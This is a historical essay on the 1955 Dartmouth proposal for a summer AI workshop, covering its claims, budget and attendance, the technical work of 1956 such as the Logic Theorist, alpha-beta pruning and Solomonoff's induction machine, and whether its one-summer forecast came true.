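# The 1955 Dartmouth proposal and its forecast of a significant advance in artificial intelligence in one summer

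## What the proposal claimed and what it asked for

In the summer of 1956, a small and shifting group of mathematicians, engineers and psychologists met at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, to work on machines that think. Nilsson (2012), in *John McCarthy*, observes that people generally regard the meeting, called the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence, as the beginning of serious work in the field. Four researchers had proposed it in a funding request dated 31 August 1955 to the Rockefeller Foundation, a private philanthropy. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for two months of research by ten men and made two claims that people still quote. One is a conjecture about what machines can do in principle, and the other is a forecast of what a good group could achieve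 in a single summer. The claims have little to do with each other, which is easy to forget because only one sentence separates them.

### Computers and labels in 1955

A computer at the time was a set of cabinets full of vacuum tubes, and few organisations had one. IBM's first production model, the 701 of 1952, rented for about $16,000 a month. IBM made only 19, mostly for national laboratories, aircraft makers and other large users, according to Columbia University's *The IBM 701 Defense Calculator*. The working memory consisted of 72 cathode-ray tubes and held about two thousand words of 36 bits each, or some nine kilobytes. The tubes were one reason the machine was unreliable at first, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM 701 Electronic Data Processing System*. IBM says the 701 could do more than 16,000 additions or 2,000 multiplications a second.

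Customers wanted these machines for arithmetic. People elsewhere were exploring the idea that a machine might learn or reason, and they had several names for the subject. Cybernetics was the mathematician Norbert Wiener's word for the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback, in which a system measures the result of its own action and corrects itself, as a thermostat does. Automata theory was the mathematics of idealised machines that pass from one state to another by fixed rules. Grace Solomonoff recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* that others spoke of "complex information processing" or thinking machines.

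As a student at Princeton, John McCarthy sketched a brain and its environment as two interacting automata, and John von Neumann urged him to write the idea up. He dropped it because the structure of such a brain would not explicitly represent anything it knew. In 1952 he and Claude Shannon began to solicit papers for a book. McCarthy hoped for papers on machine intelligence, but Shannon wanted a modest title, so the book became *Automata Studies* and most of the contributors wrote about automata. McCarthy admitted in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) that he had no right to complain, since one of those papers, by the logician Stephen Kleene, became famous. But McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) calls many of the papers "pedestrian". He chose the name "artificial intelligence" for the summer study because he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast".

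He gave another motive in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays. The new name would "escape association with" cybernetics, whose concentration on analog feedback he thought misguided, and would spare him from either accepting Wiener as a guru or arguing with him. McCarthy was recalling these events three decades or more later, and his memory did slip (in 1987 he put the sum requested at $15,000, which is too high). But his accounts of the disappointment over *Automata Studies* changed little. He also vaguely felt that he had heard the phrase "artificial intelligence" before, but he never traced it.

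McCarthy's three co-authors had different backgrounds. Shannon, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had founded information theory, the statistical study of how to send messages reliably. He had also proposed a chess program in 1950 and built a mechanical mouse that searched a maze for a goal, as McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Workshop*. Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a small learning machine as an undergraduate. It was a neuron net, the 1950s name for a neural network, which learns as training changes the links between simple units. Nathaniel Rochester ran information research at IBM, had helped design the 701, and had simulated neuron nets on IBM's computers. McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, had written his thesis on differential equations and first tried to program a computer in 1955. He spent that summer in Rochester's department, where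 the plan took shape.

### The conjecture and the forecast

The whole study rests on the conjecture. McCarthy and colleagues supposed that people can, at least "in principle", describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so exactly that a machine could simulate it. This requires that each feature can be described exactly, and that an exact description is enough for someone to build a machine that reproduces the feature. Because the claim is only about what is possible "in principle", it sets no deadline and no limit on cost. It also covers every feature of intelligence, so one feature that demonstrably defied description would disprove it, but no number of working programs could prove it. Two months at Dartmouth were unlikely to settle the question, and the proposal adopted the conjecture without arguing for it.

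The Dartmouth proposal aimed to find ways to make machines use language, form concepts and abstractions, solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", and improve themselves. It forecast that "a significant advance" could be made on "one or more of these problems" if "a carefully selected group of scientists" worked on them together for a summer.

Taken word by word, this is a cautious sentence. An advance in getting machines to use language is a step, which may fall far short of a machine that talks. "Significant" has no test attached: the authors named no program to write or theorem to prove, and no judge. "One or more" means that success on a single aim would do, and the aim about problems reserved for humans is so broad that nearly any new feat of programming might count towards it. Finally, everything depends on an "if". Let G stand for the condition that a selected group works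 together on the problem for a summer, and A₁ to A₄ for significant advances on the four aims. The forecast then has the form

G → (A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ A₃ ∨ A₄)

or, in words, if G then at least one of the four advances. Only one outcome contradicts it, namely that G holds and none of the advances appears. If the group never really works together, the forecast goes untested, however little the summer yields. A critic therefore has to show that the group met the condition and that nothing it did on any of the four aims was significant, and the authors left no measure for the second part. A defender has the opposite trouble: a claim this hard to refute earns little credit when it comes out true.

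The phrase "these problems" is somewhat ambiguous. Grammatically, it seems to refer to the four aims, but the proposal later also calls its seven research topics "collectively formulated problems for study". If those count, the forecast is even easier to satisfy.

McCarthy proposed one summer because he had heard of a summer study on some defence topic by the RAND Corporation, a research institute with military clients, that people judged a success. He reasoned that several people working full time on artificial intelligence might do as well. Nothing in the proposal derives the time span from the difficulty of the problem. McCarthy privately hoped for more than the proposal claimed. In 2006 he wrote that he had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI, meaning a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do.

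A definition of artificial intelligence is often quoted with these two claims, but it was not part of the 1955 proposal. It describes the problem as getting a machine to act "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Nilsson joins it to the conjecture with an ellipsis, as if both came from one text. Solomonoff also quotes it as part of the proposal, but adds in a footnote that the copy owned by Ray Solomonoff, one of the participants, lacks it. The sentence comes from a mailing list that a retyped copy of the proposal includes after the last research plan. In the list, McCarthy used the past tense for people who "participated in or visited" the summer project, and he gave Shannon's address as MIT, though Shannon was still at Bell in August 1955. The Computer History Museum catalogues the list separately, as McCarthy's *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence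 Problem* (1956), and Solomonoff dates it to September of that year. The date has some bearing on the forecast because the definition supplies at least a rough yardstick, a comparison with human behaviour, and the four proposers had not written one down when they made their prediction.

### Seven topics

The first topic on the list is automatic computers. The proposal states that if a machine can do a job, a general computer can be programmed to simulate that machine. It grants that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but identifies the main obstacle as "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". This was a bold claim when a computer might have nine kilobytes of memory. The forecast relies on it, because ten people can work on a shortage of ideas over a summer but not on a shortage of hardware.

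The topic called the theory of the size of a calculation concerns search. When a problem is well defined, meaning that a machine can check whether a proposed answer is right, one way to solve it is to try every possible answer in order. An answer made up of 50 yes-or-no choices has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, about a thousand million million. An IBM 701 would need more than 2,000 years to check them all, even if each check took only as long as a single addition. The proposal called for a measure of efficiency that would rule out such methods, and argued that this would require a theory of how complex different functions are. The practical remedy is heuristic search, in which the program follows rules of thumb that skip most of the possibilities but may also skip the answer.

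The proposal describes two quite different approaches to forming concepts. The first, under the heading of language, speculates that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture. To generalise is then to admit a new word along with rules that connect sentences containing it to other sentences. For example, someone who adopts the word "mammal" accepts that "this is a whale" implies "this is a mammal", which in turn implies "this has a backbone". Symbolic AI, which programs a machine to manipulate words or logical formulas by explicit rules, follows this line of thought. The proposal admits that nobody had yet stated the idea precisely or worked out examples. The second approach, arranging artificial neurons so that they form concepts, was better developed in 1955. The proposal names half a dozen people or groups already working on it and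 says that they had partial results but that the problem needed more theory.

The proposal gives the other topics a few lines each. It says that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself and that some schemes for this deserve study. It recommends classifying the kinds of abstraction and finding ways for machines to form them from sensory data. It also offers a conjecture, which it calls "clearly incomplete", that creative thinking differs from merely competent thinking by including some randomness, which intuition has to guide.

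### Four men, four plans

Each author attached his own research plan, and the plans varied in confidence. Minsky's was the most confident and came nearest to giving a date. He wrote that it is not difficult to design a machine that learns by trial and error from signals of success and failure. But in a complicated environment, such a machine advances only by "painfully slow steps" unless it can form abstractions from what it senses and matching abstractions of what it does. By pairing the two, it could predict how an action would change its surroundings. It would gradually build an internal model of the world and try out solutions there before acting. Minsky hoped that by summer 1956 he would have a model of this machine "fairly close to the stage of programming in a computer", so even under his plan, programming would not have started when the summer began.

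Rochester wanted machines to show originality. He took from the psychologist Kenneth Craik the idea that the brain builds little engines that simulate the world and predict what will happen. When no one has been able to solve a problem, he reasoned, the engine is presumably a little wrong, and the thinker has to change it in a way that accepted rules do not suggest. Rochester believed that randomness could help if it was controlled. A computer that executed a random number as an instruction once every 10,000 steps would only produce chaos and then stop. Researchers could find out how the brain uses controlled randomness and copy it, or they could choose a class of problems that require originality and try to write a program to solve them. He expected either approach to succeed eventually, but found it unclear "how many years or generations it would take". His own simulations of neuron nets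 had taught him about the nets but had not given him a way to solve such problems.

Rochester's remark appears a few pages after the forecast of a significant advance in one summer. The two are compatible, since an advance is less than a solution, but the remark is evidence against the view that all four authors expected a thinking machine by the autumn of 1956.

Shannon was unsure whether he could stay for the full two months, and offered two research topics. One was how to compute reliably with unreliable parts, a problem similar to his earlier one of sending messages over a noisy channel. The other was how to design simplified brains together with simplified environments for them to adapt to. He remarked that people discussing mechanised intelligence tend to think of the most advanced activities, such as proving theorems, writing music or playing chess. He proposed to start with a simple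 environment that was merely indifferent to the machine, and to work up in easy stages.

McCarthy proposed to study language. He thought that applying trial and error directly to sensation and movement would not lead to any very complicated behaviour. It had to be applied to conjectures, which people apparently use language to formulate and test. He listed four properties of English that he said existing formal languages lacked. Its arguments can be concise, it can set up any other language within itself, its users can refer to themselves and to their progress on a problem, and its rules, if completely formulated, would cover conjecture as well as proof. McCarthy wanted to construct an artificial language with these properties, in which short English statements would have short counterparts, and he hoped to use it to program a machine that learned to play games well.

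### The working plan and the budget

The forecast depends on a group working together, but the proposal describes four separate projects and sets no common task. The working plan did little to connect them. The organisers would send the proposal to likely participants, ask what each would like to work on, and invite those who seemed able to contribute most. Members would circulate their earlier work and ideas in the months beforehand. At Dartmouth they would hold regular research seminars and otherwise work alone or in informal small groups.

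They asked the foundation for $13,500, which they broke down as follows.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six faculty salaries at $1,200 | $7,200 |
| Two graduate students at $700 | $1,400 |
| Travel and rent for eight people, averaging $300 | $2,400 |
| Secretarial and organisational expenses | $850 |
| Additional travel | $600 |
| Contingencies | $550 |
| Total as stated | $13,500 |

The lines add up to $13,000, which is $500 off the stated total. The budget assumed that Bell and IBM would pay their own men, two of whom would join the six salaried scientists and two students to make up the ten. It has no line for computer time, and the whole sum would not have rented an IBM 701 for a month, which fits the view that the missing ingredient was ideas. McCarthy and Shannon had already sounded out Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, in June 1955, and he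 doubted that money would be available for something so visionary. In November he offered $7,500, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

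## What happened in the summer of 1956

McCarthy and Shannon met Robert Morison in June 1955 and suggested people to invite, including John von Neumann and the psychologist Donald Hebb. Morison still had some doubts after the written proposal. Warren Weaver, a Rockefeller Foundation colleague who knew applied mathematics well, gave the plan restrained support and left the decision to him. Morison eventually offered $7,500 to cover five weeks instead of the proposed two months. In his letter to McCarthy, he said the field was challenging in the long run but hard to grasp, and that this suggested "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach".

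The Rockefeller Archive Center dates that letter to 30 November 1955, which must be right, because Morison was still deciding whether to pay for the summer project. Grace Solomonoff, the widow of the participant Ray Solomonoff, also lists it under November 1955, but the file name she gives points to 21 November 1956, and she cites the same entry for a later letter about the summer's results.

### Who came, and for how long

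In late May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison a list of eleven people. He expected six of them for the whole period: himself, Minsky, Ray Solomonoff, the engineer Julian Bigelow, the British information theorist Donald MacKay, and John Holland. Oliver Selfridge, who had links to Wiener's cybernetics group, would come for four weeks, as would Shannon and Rochester. Allen Newell of RAND and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Tech would come for the first two weeks. McCarthy also named a common task, which the proposal lacked. The group would concentrate on programming a computer "to form concepts and to form generalizations", though he warned that this might change once people arrived.

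MacKay and Holland never came. Of the other nine, only McCarthy, Minsky and Solomonoff stayed throughout. McCarthy recalled that Newell and Simon stayed only a few days. Rochester was busy with a new computer, the IBM 704, and for three weeks sent a student, Trenchard More, in his place. Other people visited, some for a day or less. Solomonoff listed 20 people who came, 11 of whom had not been on McCarthy's list in May, including the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician John Nash. Trenchard More's list has 32 names, but he included people whose attendance someone had only suggested, such as Wiener, so Solomonoff's is the better guide.

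Many accounts, including one in the student newspaper The Dartmouth (2023), say the workshop lasted six weeks. The Rockefeller Archive Center says five, which matches the grant better than the event. Ray Solomonoff wrote that it ran for "roughly eight weeks", from about 18 June to 17 August, and Minsky's and More's notes agree. Those dates span nine working weeks, although only a few people were there at the start.

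Between three and about eight people attended the daily sessions, on the top floor of the mathematics department. More took attendance in the week of 23 July:

| Participant | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| More | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Minsky | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Solomonoff | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Ashby | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Robinson | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
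| McCulloch | – | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Culver | – | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Number present | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Attendance averaged just under five people a day that week, which was not particularly low compared with other weeks. The week before, the same four people came every day, and Minsky was not one of them.

Usually someone led a discussion of his own work. On that Monday, Ashby described his homeostat, an electromechanical device of four connected units, each with a magnetic needle. When a needle swung too far, the machine rewired some of its own connections and tried again until all the needles settled. Solomonoff noted that it stored no earlier solutions, so if it learned to handle one situation and then another, it took just as long to relearn the first. More noted that the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of units. McCarthy thought the only real problem was search and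 how to speed it up. According to Hertog (2026), More wrote in the fifth week that McCarthy was increasingly interested in "writing a program that will write programs".

### The search for a common problem

On 7 August McCarthy asked the group about taking up chess as a shared project, possibly on an IBM 704, and Solomonoff wrote down the reactions. McCarthy was "still strong for chess". Shannon was interested in the game but not very enthusiastic about its relevance to artificial intelligence. Selfridge did not think much of the idea but would go along with it. Rochester would too if there was nothing better, though he preferred to have a machine solve problems from William Feller's textbook on probability. Bigelow would tolerate chess or any other approach, and was less optimistic about how good thinking machines could become in a few years. Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program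 at IBM, thought checkers would do as well, but did not seem happy about how to get learning out of that game either. Minsky was "very much against chess". He wanted more interest in his own geometry approach, which Rochester liked but found too vague to start on.

No joint project followed, and even if everyone had agreed to one, they would have had only ten days left to work on it. None of the reactions Solomonoff recorded mentions concept formation, the task McCarthy had described to Morison in May. The summer's technical results therefore came from individuals and small teams, several of whom had started their work well before June.

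### The Logic Theorist

Newell and Simon brought the most finished work, a program called the Logic Theorist. They had designed it with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at RAND, to find proofs in the part of logic that deals with "not", "or" and "implies". They took its axioms from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

The program starts from the statement it has to prove and works backwards. It first tries substitution, replacing the variables in an axiom or earlier theorem in the hope of matching the goal. Suppose the goal is (p ⊃ ¬p) ⊃ ¬p, or "if p implies not-p, then not-p". One of the axioms is (p ∨ p) ⊃ p, or "if p or p, then p". Putting ¬p in place of p gives

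(¬p ∨ ¬p) ⊃ ¬p

*Principia* defines "a implies b" as "not-a or b", so ¬p ∨ ¬p is another way to write p ⊃ ¬p, and the proof is complete.

When substitution fails, the program creates a subproblem. In detachment, it looks for a known theorem a ⊃ b in which b matches the goal, then tries to prove a. In chaining, for a goal of the form a ⊃ c, it looks for a known theorem a ⊃ b, then tries to prove b ⊃ c. Subproblems can lead to others, so the program stops creating them when it reaches a limit on effort. The search is heuristic, so it sometimes stops without finding a proof that exists.

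Work on Newell and Simon's program began in 1955. In January 1956 Simon gave his wife, his three children and some graduate students a card each, and each person acted as one component of the program, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. That page also states that Newell and Simon demonstrated the program at Dartmouth, and McCarthy later remembered them as having results from a computer. But Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, found that the program was not yet completely running on any machine when they arrived. It produced its first proof on a machine in August 1956, on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer in California. A computing chronology, *August 09*, dates that proof to August 9, a week before the workshop ended. Newell and Simon therefore probably had a design to show at Dartmouth, along with the results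 of working through it by hand.

In later experiments on the JOHNNIAC, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. For each theorem, Newell, Shaw and Simon let it use all the preceding ones, including any it had failed to prove. It also found a shorter proof than Whitehead and Russell's for theorem 2.85, which is not one of those 52.

David Moews has since run the version that Newell and Simon published in 1956, probably for the first time on any machine. He had to repair it first because, for example, one routine would replace a variable with an expression containing that same variable, and then loop forever. The published version could recognise that it had found a proof but could not print it. The repaired program proved 40 of the 52 theorems. Newell and Simon had written in May 1956 that hand simulations suggested it would prove the theorems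 of the chapter, so they were too optimistic, but the design was sound. Newell, Shaw and Simon later generalised their methods in a program called the General Problem Solver.

### Checkers, chess and alpha-beta pruning

Shrager (2026), in an earlier paper also called *Executable Archaeology*, dates Samuel's checkers program to a couple of years before the Logic Theorist and calls it the first system to learn from playing against itself. The program scored board positions and adjusted its scoring with experience. When Samuel spoke on 6 August, Solomonoff noted that he was "entirely interested in the learning problem, not so much in checkers". Judging by the same notes, Samuel had found that the program played well even when its scoring was "seriously wrong". It eventually played better than Samuel. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of their correspondence games and drew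 one other game, attributing the draw to hurried play.

On 8 August, Alex Bernstein of IBM described a chess program he was still building. It used a list of priorities to choose only seven moves to consider at each turn. Even so, looking four moves ahead, two for each side, produced 7⁴, or 2,401, final positions. McCarthy responded by suggesting what is now called alpha-beta pruning.

A chess program of this kind scores the positions at the end of its search and assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose it has two possible moves, A and B, and each allows two replies:

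| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | not examined | at most 2 |

The opponent would answer A with the first reply, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B holds the program to 2. Even if the second reply might lead to a score of 100 or −100, the opponent can always choose the first, so B is worth at most 2 and the program can choose A without looking further. In Bernstein's case, if the program always happened to examine the best moves first, it would need to score only 97 of the 2,401 positions. Unlike his rule of considering seven moves, which might leave out the best one, alpha-beta pruning never changes the value that a full search would find.

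Bernstein was unconvinced. In a letter to Nilsson, McCarthy (1973) wrote that he first thought of alpha-beta pruning at Dartmouth, but that its history is complicated because "those who devised it didn't make much of it". The claim that it originated there rests on his memory. The method became standard, and the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* describes combining it with minimax look-ahead as the best approach to chess programming.

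Bernstein might have found Newell and Simon more useful, since they had also worked on chess. But he was not there when they were, and learned only later that they had independently reached some of the same ideas, according to *The History of Computer Chess*.

### A geometry prover and a programming language

Newell, Shaw and Simon had considered geometry in October 1955 but soon switched to logic, because they did not want to simulate diagrams and visual perception. Minsky thought the diagram could help. To prove that two angles are equal, a program might look for two congruent triangles that contain them. A figure with several lines contains many pairs of triangles, and trying to prove each pair congruent would waste most of the effort. Minsky's idea was to check each statement against the figure first and try to prove only those that were true in it. If the figure is accurate and two triangles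 in it plainly differ in size, no valid proof can show that they are congruent, so the program can safely skip them. A pair that looks congruent still needs a proof, because the match may be a coincidence.

Minsky said that he could simulate the procedure by hand in about an hour. He discussed it with the group on 13 August, and Rochester, who had expressed reservations the week before, took the idea back to IBM. Herbert Gelernter, a new physics PhD who had not been at the workshop, started on the project in September 1956 and had a working geometry prover by 1959. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy called it IBM's best work in artificial intelligence up to 1987.

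Lisp, which became one of the field's main programming languages, also came partly out of Gelernter's project. Newell, Shaw and Simon had designed a series of languages called IPL to handle lists. A list is a chain of memory cells in which each cell holds an item and the address of the next cell. A program can extend or rearrange a formula stored this way by changing a few addresses, without knowing in advance how much memory the formula will need. McCarthy thought lists were a great idea but disliked IPL. He immediately considered adding list operations to Fortran, IBM's language for numerical work, which was not quite ready for use.

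McCarthy, as a consultant to Gelernter, proposed such a language, and the team built it. It did not allow recursion, in which a function calls itself, and this was a serious limitation because formulas contain smaller formulas. The natural way to count the connectives in a ⊃ b is to count those in a, count those in b, and add one. The function also needs a rule for stopping, such as "if the formula is a single variable, the answer is zero". McCarthy invented conditional expressions to handle such choices, concluded that Fortran was inadequate, and started on Lisp in the autumn of 1958.

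This is the clearest case of people at the workshop changing each other's work, in which one IBM project drew on ideas from Minsky and from Newell, Shaw and Simon. It is harder to say how much this depended on the workshop, because McCarthy had talked to Newell and Simon about their program at Carnegie Tech before he invited them and might well have taken up lists anyway.

### Solomonoff's inductive inference machine

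Most of the others worked on deduction, but Ray Solomonoff wanted a machine that learned general rules from examples. He had sent the organisers an outline that began with the question "What is probability?" in March 1956, and he wrote 175 pages on induction during the summer. The paper that came out of this, Solomonoff's *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956), describes a machine that receives correctly worked problems on a grid, such as these two:

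```
=  1 0 0 1        ~  0 1 0 1
   1 0 0 1           1 0 1 0
```

The sign = means that the lower row copies the upper one, and ~ means that it swaps 0 and 1. The machine starts without these rules. It looks for small patterns of symbols in fixed positions and uses them to predict a missing symbol. One useful pattern predicts a 1 below any 1 that directly follows =. Another extends the copying along the row. If a 1 stands above a 1 and the next symbol in the upper row is 0, it predicts a 0 below that 0. The machine keeps the patterns that predict well, combines them into new ones, tests those and repeats the process.

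Solomonoff described this in almost enough detail for someone to program it. He admitted that it could learn only the simplest arithmetic operations and would need significant changes before it learned "anything interesting", but he expected that more complete versions would eventually prove theorems, play good chess and answer questions in English. When he presented the idea on 10 July, Shannon suggested simulating it by hand, and McCarthy worried about how long some of the searches would take.

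Later that month, McCarthy gave Solomonoff a more useful idea. He argued in a talk that every well-defined mathematical problem can be stated as inverting a machine: given a machine M and a desired output s, find an input p such that M(p) = s. Solomonoff asked how this applied to induction, meaning predicting the next symbol in a long sequence. McCarthy answered the next day by describing someone who wanders about an old house and finds a computer printing out that sequence, about to print the next symbol. He suggested that this person would bet on the computer being right.

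Solomonoff made a long note of the idea, and it helped him reach algorithmic probability, which he published in full in 1964. The method considers all the programs that could have printed the sequence so far and weighs their predictions for the next symbol. Shorter programs get more weight, with each additional binary digit halving a program's weight. Minsky credited Solomonoff's early work on induction with turning him from neuron nets to symbolic AI, and wrote that these ideas "completely replaced my older approach". He wrote this more than fifty years later for a memorial to Solomonoff, so he may have given him too much credit.

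### What reached print

The workshop never produced a final report. Minsky had recommended Solomonoff in March partly because he constantly filled notebooks with other people's ideas, so if he came, most of the work of writing a report "may be done automatically". Those notebooks and More's notes are now the main record of the discussions. Rauner Library's *The birth of "A.I."* (2026) explains that the college has few documents because it did not formally sponsor or organise the event. Participants circulated papers, and an index of Solomonoff's files, the *Directory of Box A*, lists Minsky's *A Framework for an Artificial Intelligence* and McCarthy's *On the Speed of Turing Machines*. In November 1956 McCarthy sent Morison a copy of Solomonoff's paper. Morison replied that he was pleased the seminar had "progressed far enough" for some of its ideas to be worked out so fully.

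McCarthy had intended to present several speakers and reports from the summer at the Institute of Radio Engineers' symposium on information theory, held at MIT in September 1956, but he missed a deadline. At the symposium, he gave a summary of the workshop and Solomonoff handed out his paper, but the published proceedings include neither. The proceedings include Newell and Simon's paper on the Logic Theorist and one by Rochester and colleagues, who had simulated Hebb's theory that nerve cells organise themselves into groups that fire together. Both papers came from work that had begun before the workshop.

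## Was the forecast right?

The proposal gave no measure of success, so anyone judging the forecast has to choose one. Its wording fairly naturally suggests four tests. A result should serve one of the four aims the forecast covered (using language, forming concepts, solving problems reserved for humans, and self-improvement). It should have begun at the workshop, since otherwise the summer deserves little credit. It should have come from joint work, because the forecast was about a group working together. And the participants should have reached it before they went home in August 1956.

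| Result | On a listed aim | Began at the workshop | Joint work there | Reached that summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist | Yes | No | No | Yes, in California |
| Checkers program | Yes | No | No | Already learning before it |
| Geometry prover | Yes | Yes | Partly | Idea only; program by 1959 |
| Alpha-beta pruning | Indirectly | Probably | Barely | Idea only |
| List processing | Indirectly | No | Partly | No; Lisp began in 1958 |
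| Solomonoff's induction | Yes | No | Partly | First paper; full theory in 1964 |

No result passes all four. Some of the entries are open to argument, especially those for alpha-beta pruning. In his oral history for the Computer History Museum, McCarthy said that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote a big article on the method's origins but never established who did what. The question is complicated because the method has a weak form and a strong form. Samuel's checkers program and Newell and Simon's chess program both contained some version, possibly the strong one, so McCarthy may have had the idea at Dartmouth without being the first. The joint work on it was one exchange with Bernstein, who did not take McCarthy's advice. Paul Abrahams, a graduate student at MIT, later used McCarthy's proposal in a program that looked for checkmates in three moves.

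The geometry prover comes closest to fulfilling the forecast. It passes every test if an idea counts as an advance and conversations between Minsky and Rochester count as joint work, but those are large concessions. In August 1956 the prover existed only on paper, and nobody could be sure it would work on a computer until Gelernter got it running.

### How the verdict depends on the reading

On the loosest reading, the forecast was right if anyone made a significant advance on one of the aims that summer. The Logic Theorist met that standard when it produced its first proof on a machine on 9 August. Ray Solomonoff still remembered the program's effect in July 2006, when he returned to the college for AI@50, the workshop's fiftieth-anniversary meeting. "It felt like it was magic," he said, according to The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs*, and he called the idea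 that a machine could do such things "sort of a breakthrough". But Newell, Shaw and Simon would presumably have had their proof that month even if nobody had gone to New Hampshire, so this reading credits the proposers with other people's work.

The forecast is more fairly read as predicting that people at the workshop would produce something new while they were there. Minsky's use of diagrams, McCarthy's pruning and Solomonoff's paper would all qualify, which would make the forecast modestly right. It is hard to say whether any of them was "significant" at the time, since none was yet a running program. Minsky's idea is probably the strongest candidate, because it led directly to a working prover within three years.

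Read strictly, the forecast applies only if the selected group works together on the problem for a summer. The group never did, so the workshop did not test the forecast.

That defence is correct, but it does the proposers little good, because arranging the joint work was their job. A foundation that pays for a summer study wants to know how likely the whole plan is to succeed. If A is a significant advance on at least one aim, that probability is

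P(G and A) = P(G) × P(A | G)

A forecast can be true even if the plan built on it is poor. To use invented figures, suppose a group that really worked together had a 90% chance of a significant advance, but the organisers had only a 20% chance of getting such a group. The foundation would then be paying for an 18% chance of success through joint work.

The organisers had some warning that P(G) was low, since their own proposal set no common task. But in a letter of March 1956 that Grace Solomonoff quotes, Minsky bet that by the start of the project they would all have "an unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters" and would waste little time on such trivialities. His prediction was unconditional, and it was wrong. In August the participants could not agree on chess, and at some point in the summer they spent part of an afternoon looking up "heuristic" in a dictionary.

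### What the participants thought of it

Ray Solomonoff wrote in his notes summing up the summer that the project "wasn't very suggestive", and he listed what he had gained from it. He had written his report and had it reproduced, which he marked as very important, met some interesting people, and "got idea of how poor most thought in this field is". His last entries were the ideas that search might be an important problem and that "these guys" might eventually invent a thinking machine simply by working on "more and more interesting special problems". The second idea was quite a concession from Solomonoff, who thought the others were going too deeply into particular problems instead of asking what many problems had in common.

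Trenchard More was much more favourable. He described each member's interests in detail and felt that many of them had influenced him. Grace Solomonoff lists eleven people he mentioned. Arthur Samuel remembered the summer as "very interesting, very stimulating, very exciting". These opinions do not really conflict with Ray Solomonoff's, because More, a student, and Samuel, a visitor, were praising the company and the conversation rather than a significant advance on any of the four stated aims.

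In a filmed interview in 2006, Solomonoff said he thought McCarthy had expected them all to work together and "get something really going by the end of the conference", and then he burst out laughing. He was probably laughing at the idea that this particular group would work together. Hertog takes him to be laughing at the absurdity of imagining AI as a reality, but that seems unlikely, because in the same year Solomonoff told The Dartmouth that he expected "a lot of progress in the next few years", and at AI@50 he predicted that really smart machines were not far off.

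### McCarthy's explanations

McCarthy judged his own project severely, but his reasons changed over the years. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, written in 1987, he conceded a "meager direct scientific result", though perhaps no more meager than that of many conferences. He mainly blamed the timing. He thought the foundation had acted remarkably fast in providing the money in December 1955, but by then most people had fairly firm plans for the summer. In hindsight, he wrote, they should have tried for 1957. He also wrote that there was no real joint work, that people already working on artificial intelligence mainly continued as before, and that people who mainly worked on other problems did not start on it.

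In his 2006 account, McCarthy gave two reasons why the workshop had not gone as planned. The first was that the foundation had given only half the money, but "the main reason" was that the participants had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them", so they came at different times and for different periods. A year later he told the Computer History Museum that his hope of substantial progress in a summer had been "very much over optimistic". In another interview, which Grace Solomonoff dates to 2011, he again cited money and other commitments.

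More money would have paid for more weeks of people's time, but it probably would not have given them a common project. McCarthy believed that they had not spent all of the $7,500. Rochester was on IBM's payroll, and the 704 computer kept him away for three weeks. The best evidence is that McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed for the whole summer, as long as a full grant could have paid for, and each still worked on his own ideas. Minsky was the strongest opponent of the one joint project that McCarthy suggested.

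A later date would have solved some of the conflicts over summer plans, but it would have done no more than money to change what people wanted to work on. Nor would it have brought in von Neumann, one of two absent people who McCarthy thought might have played important roles. He was already ill in the summer of 1956 and died early in 1957. (The other was Alan Turing, who had died in 1954.)

McCarthy's harshest verdict, written in 2006, was that his hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI "was not realized at Dartmouth". The proposal had forecast much less than that, so his verdict does not settle whether the forecast was wrong. His remark about over-optimism counts more against the forecast, because the phrase "substantial progress" is close to what he and his co-authors had predicted.

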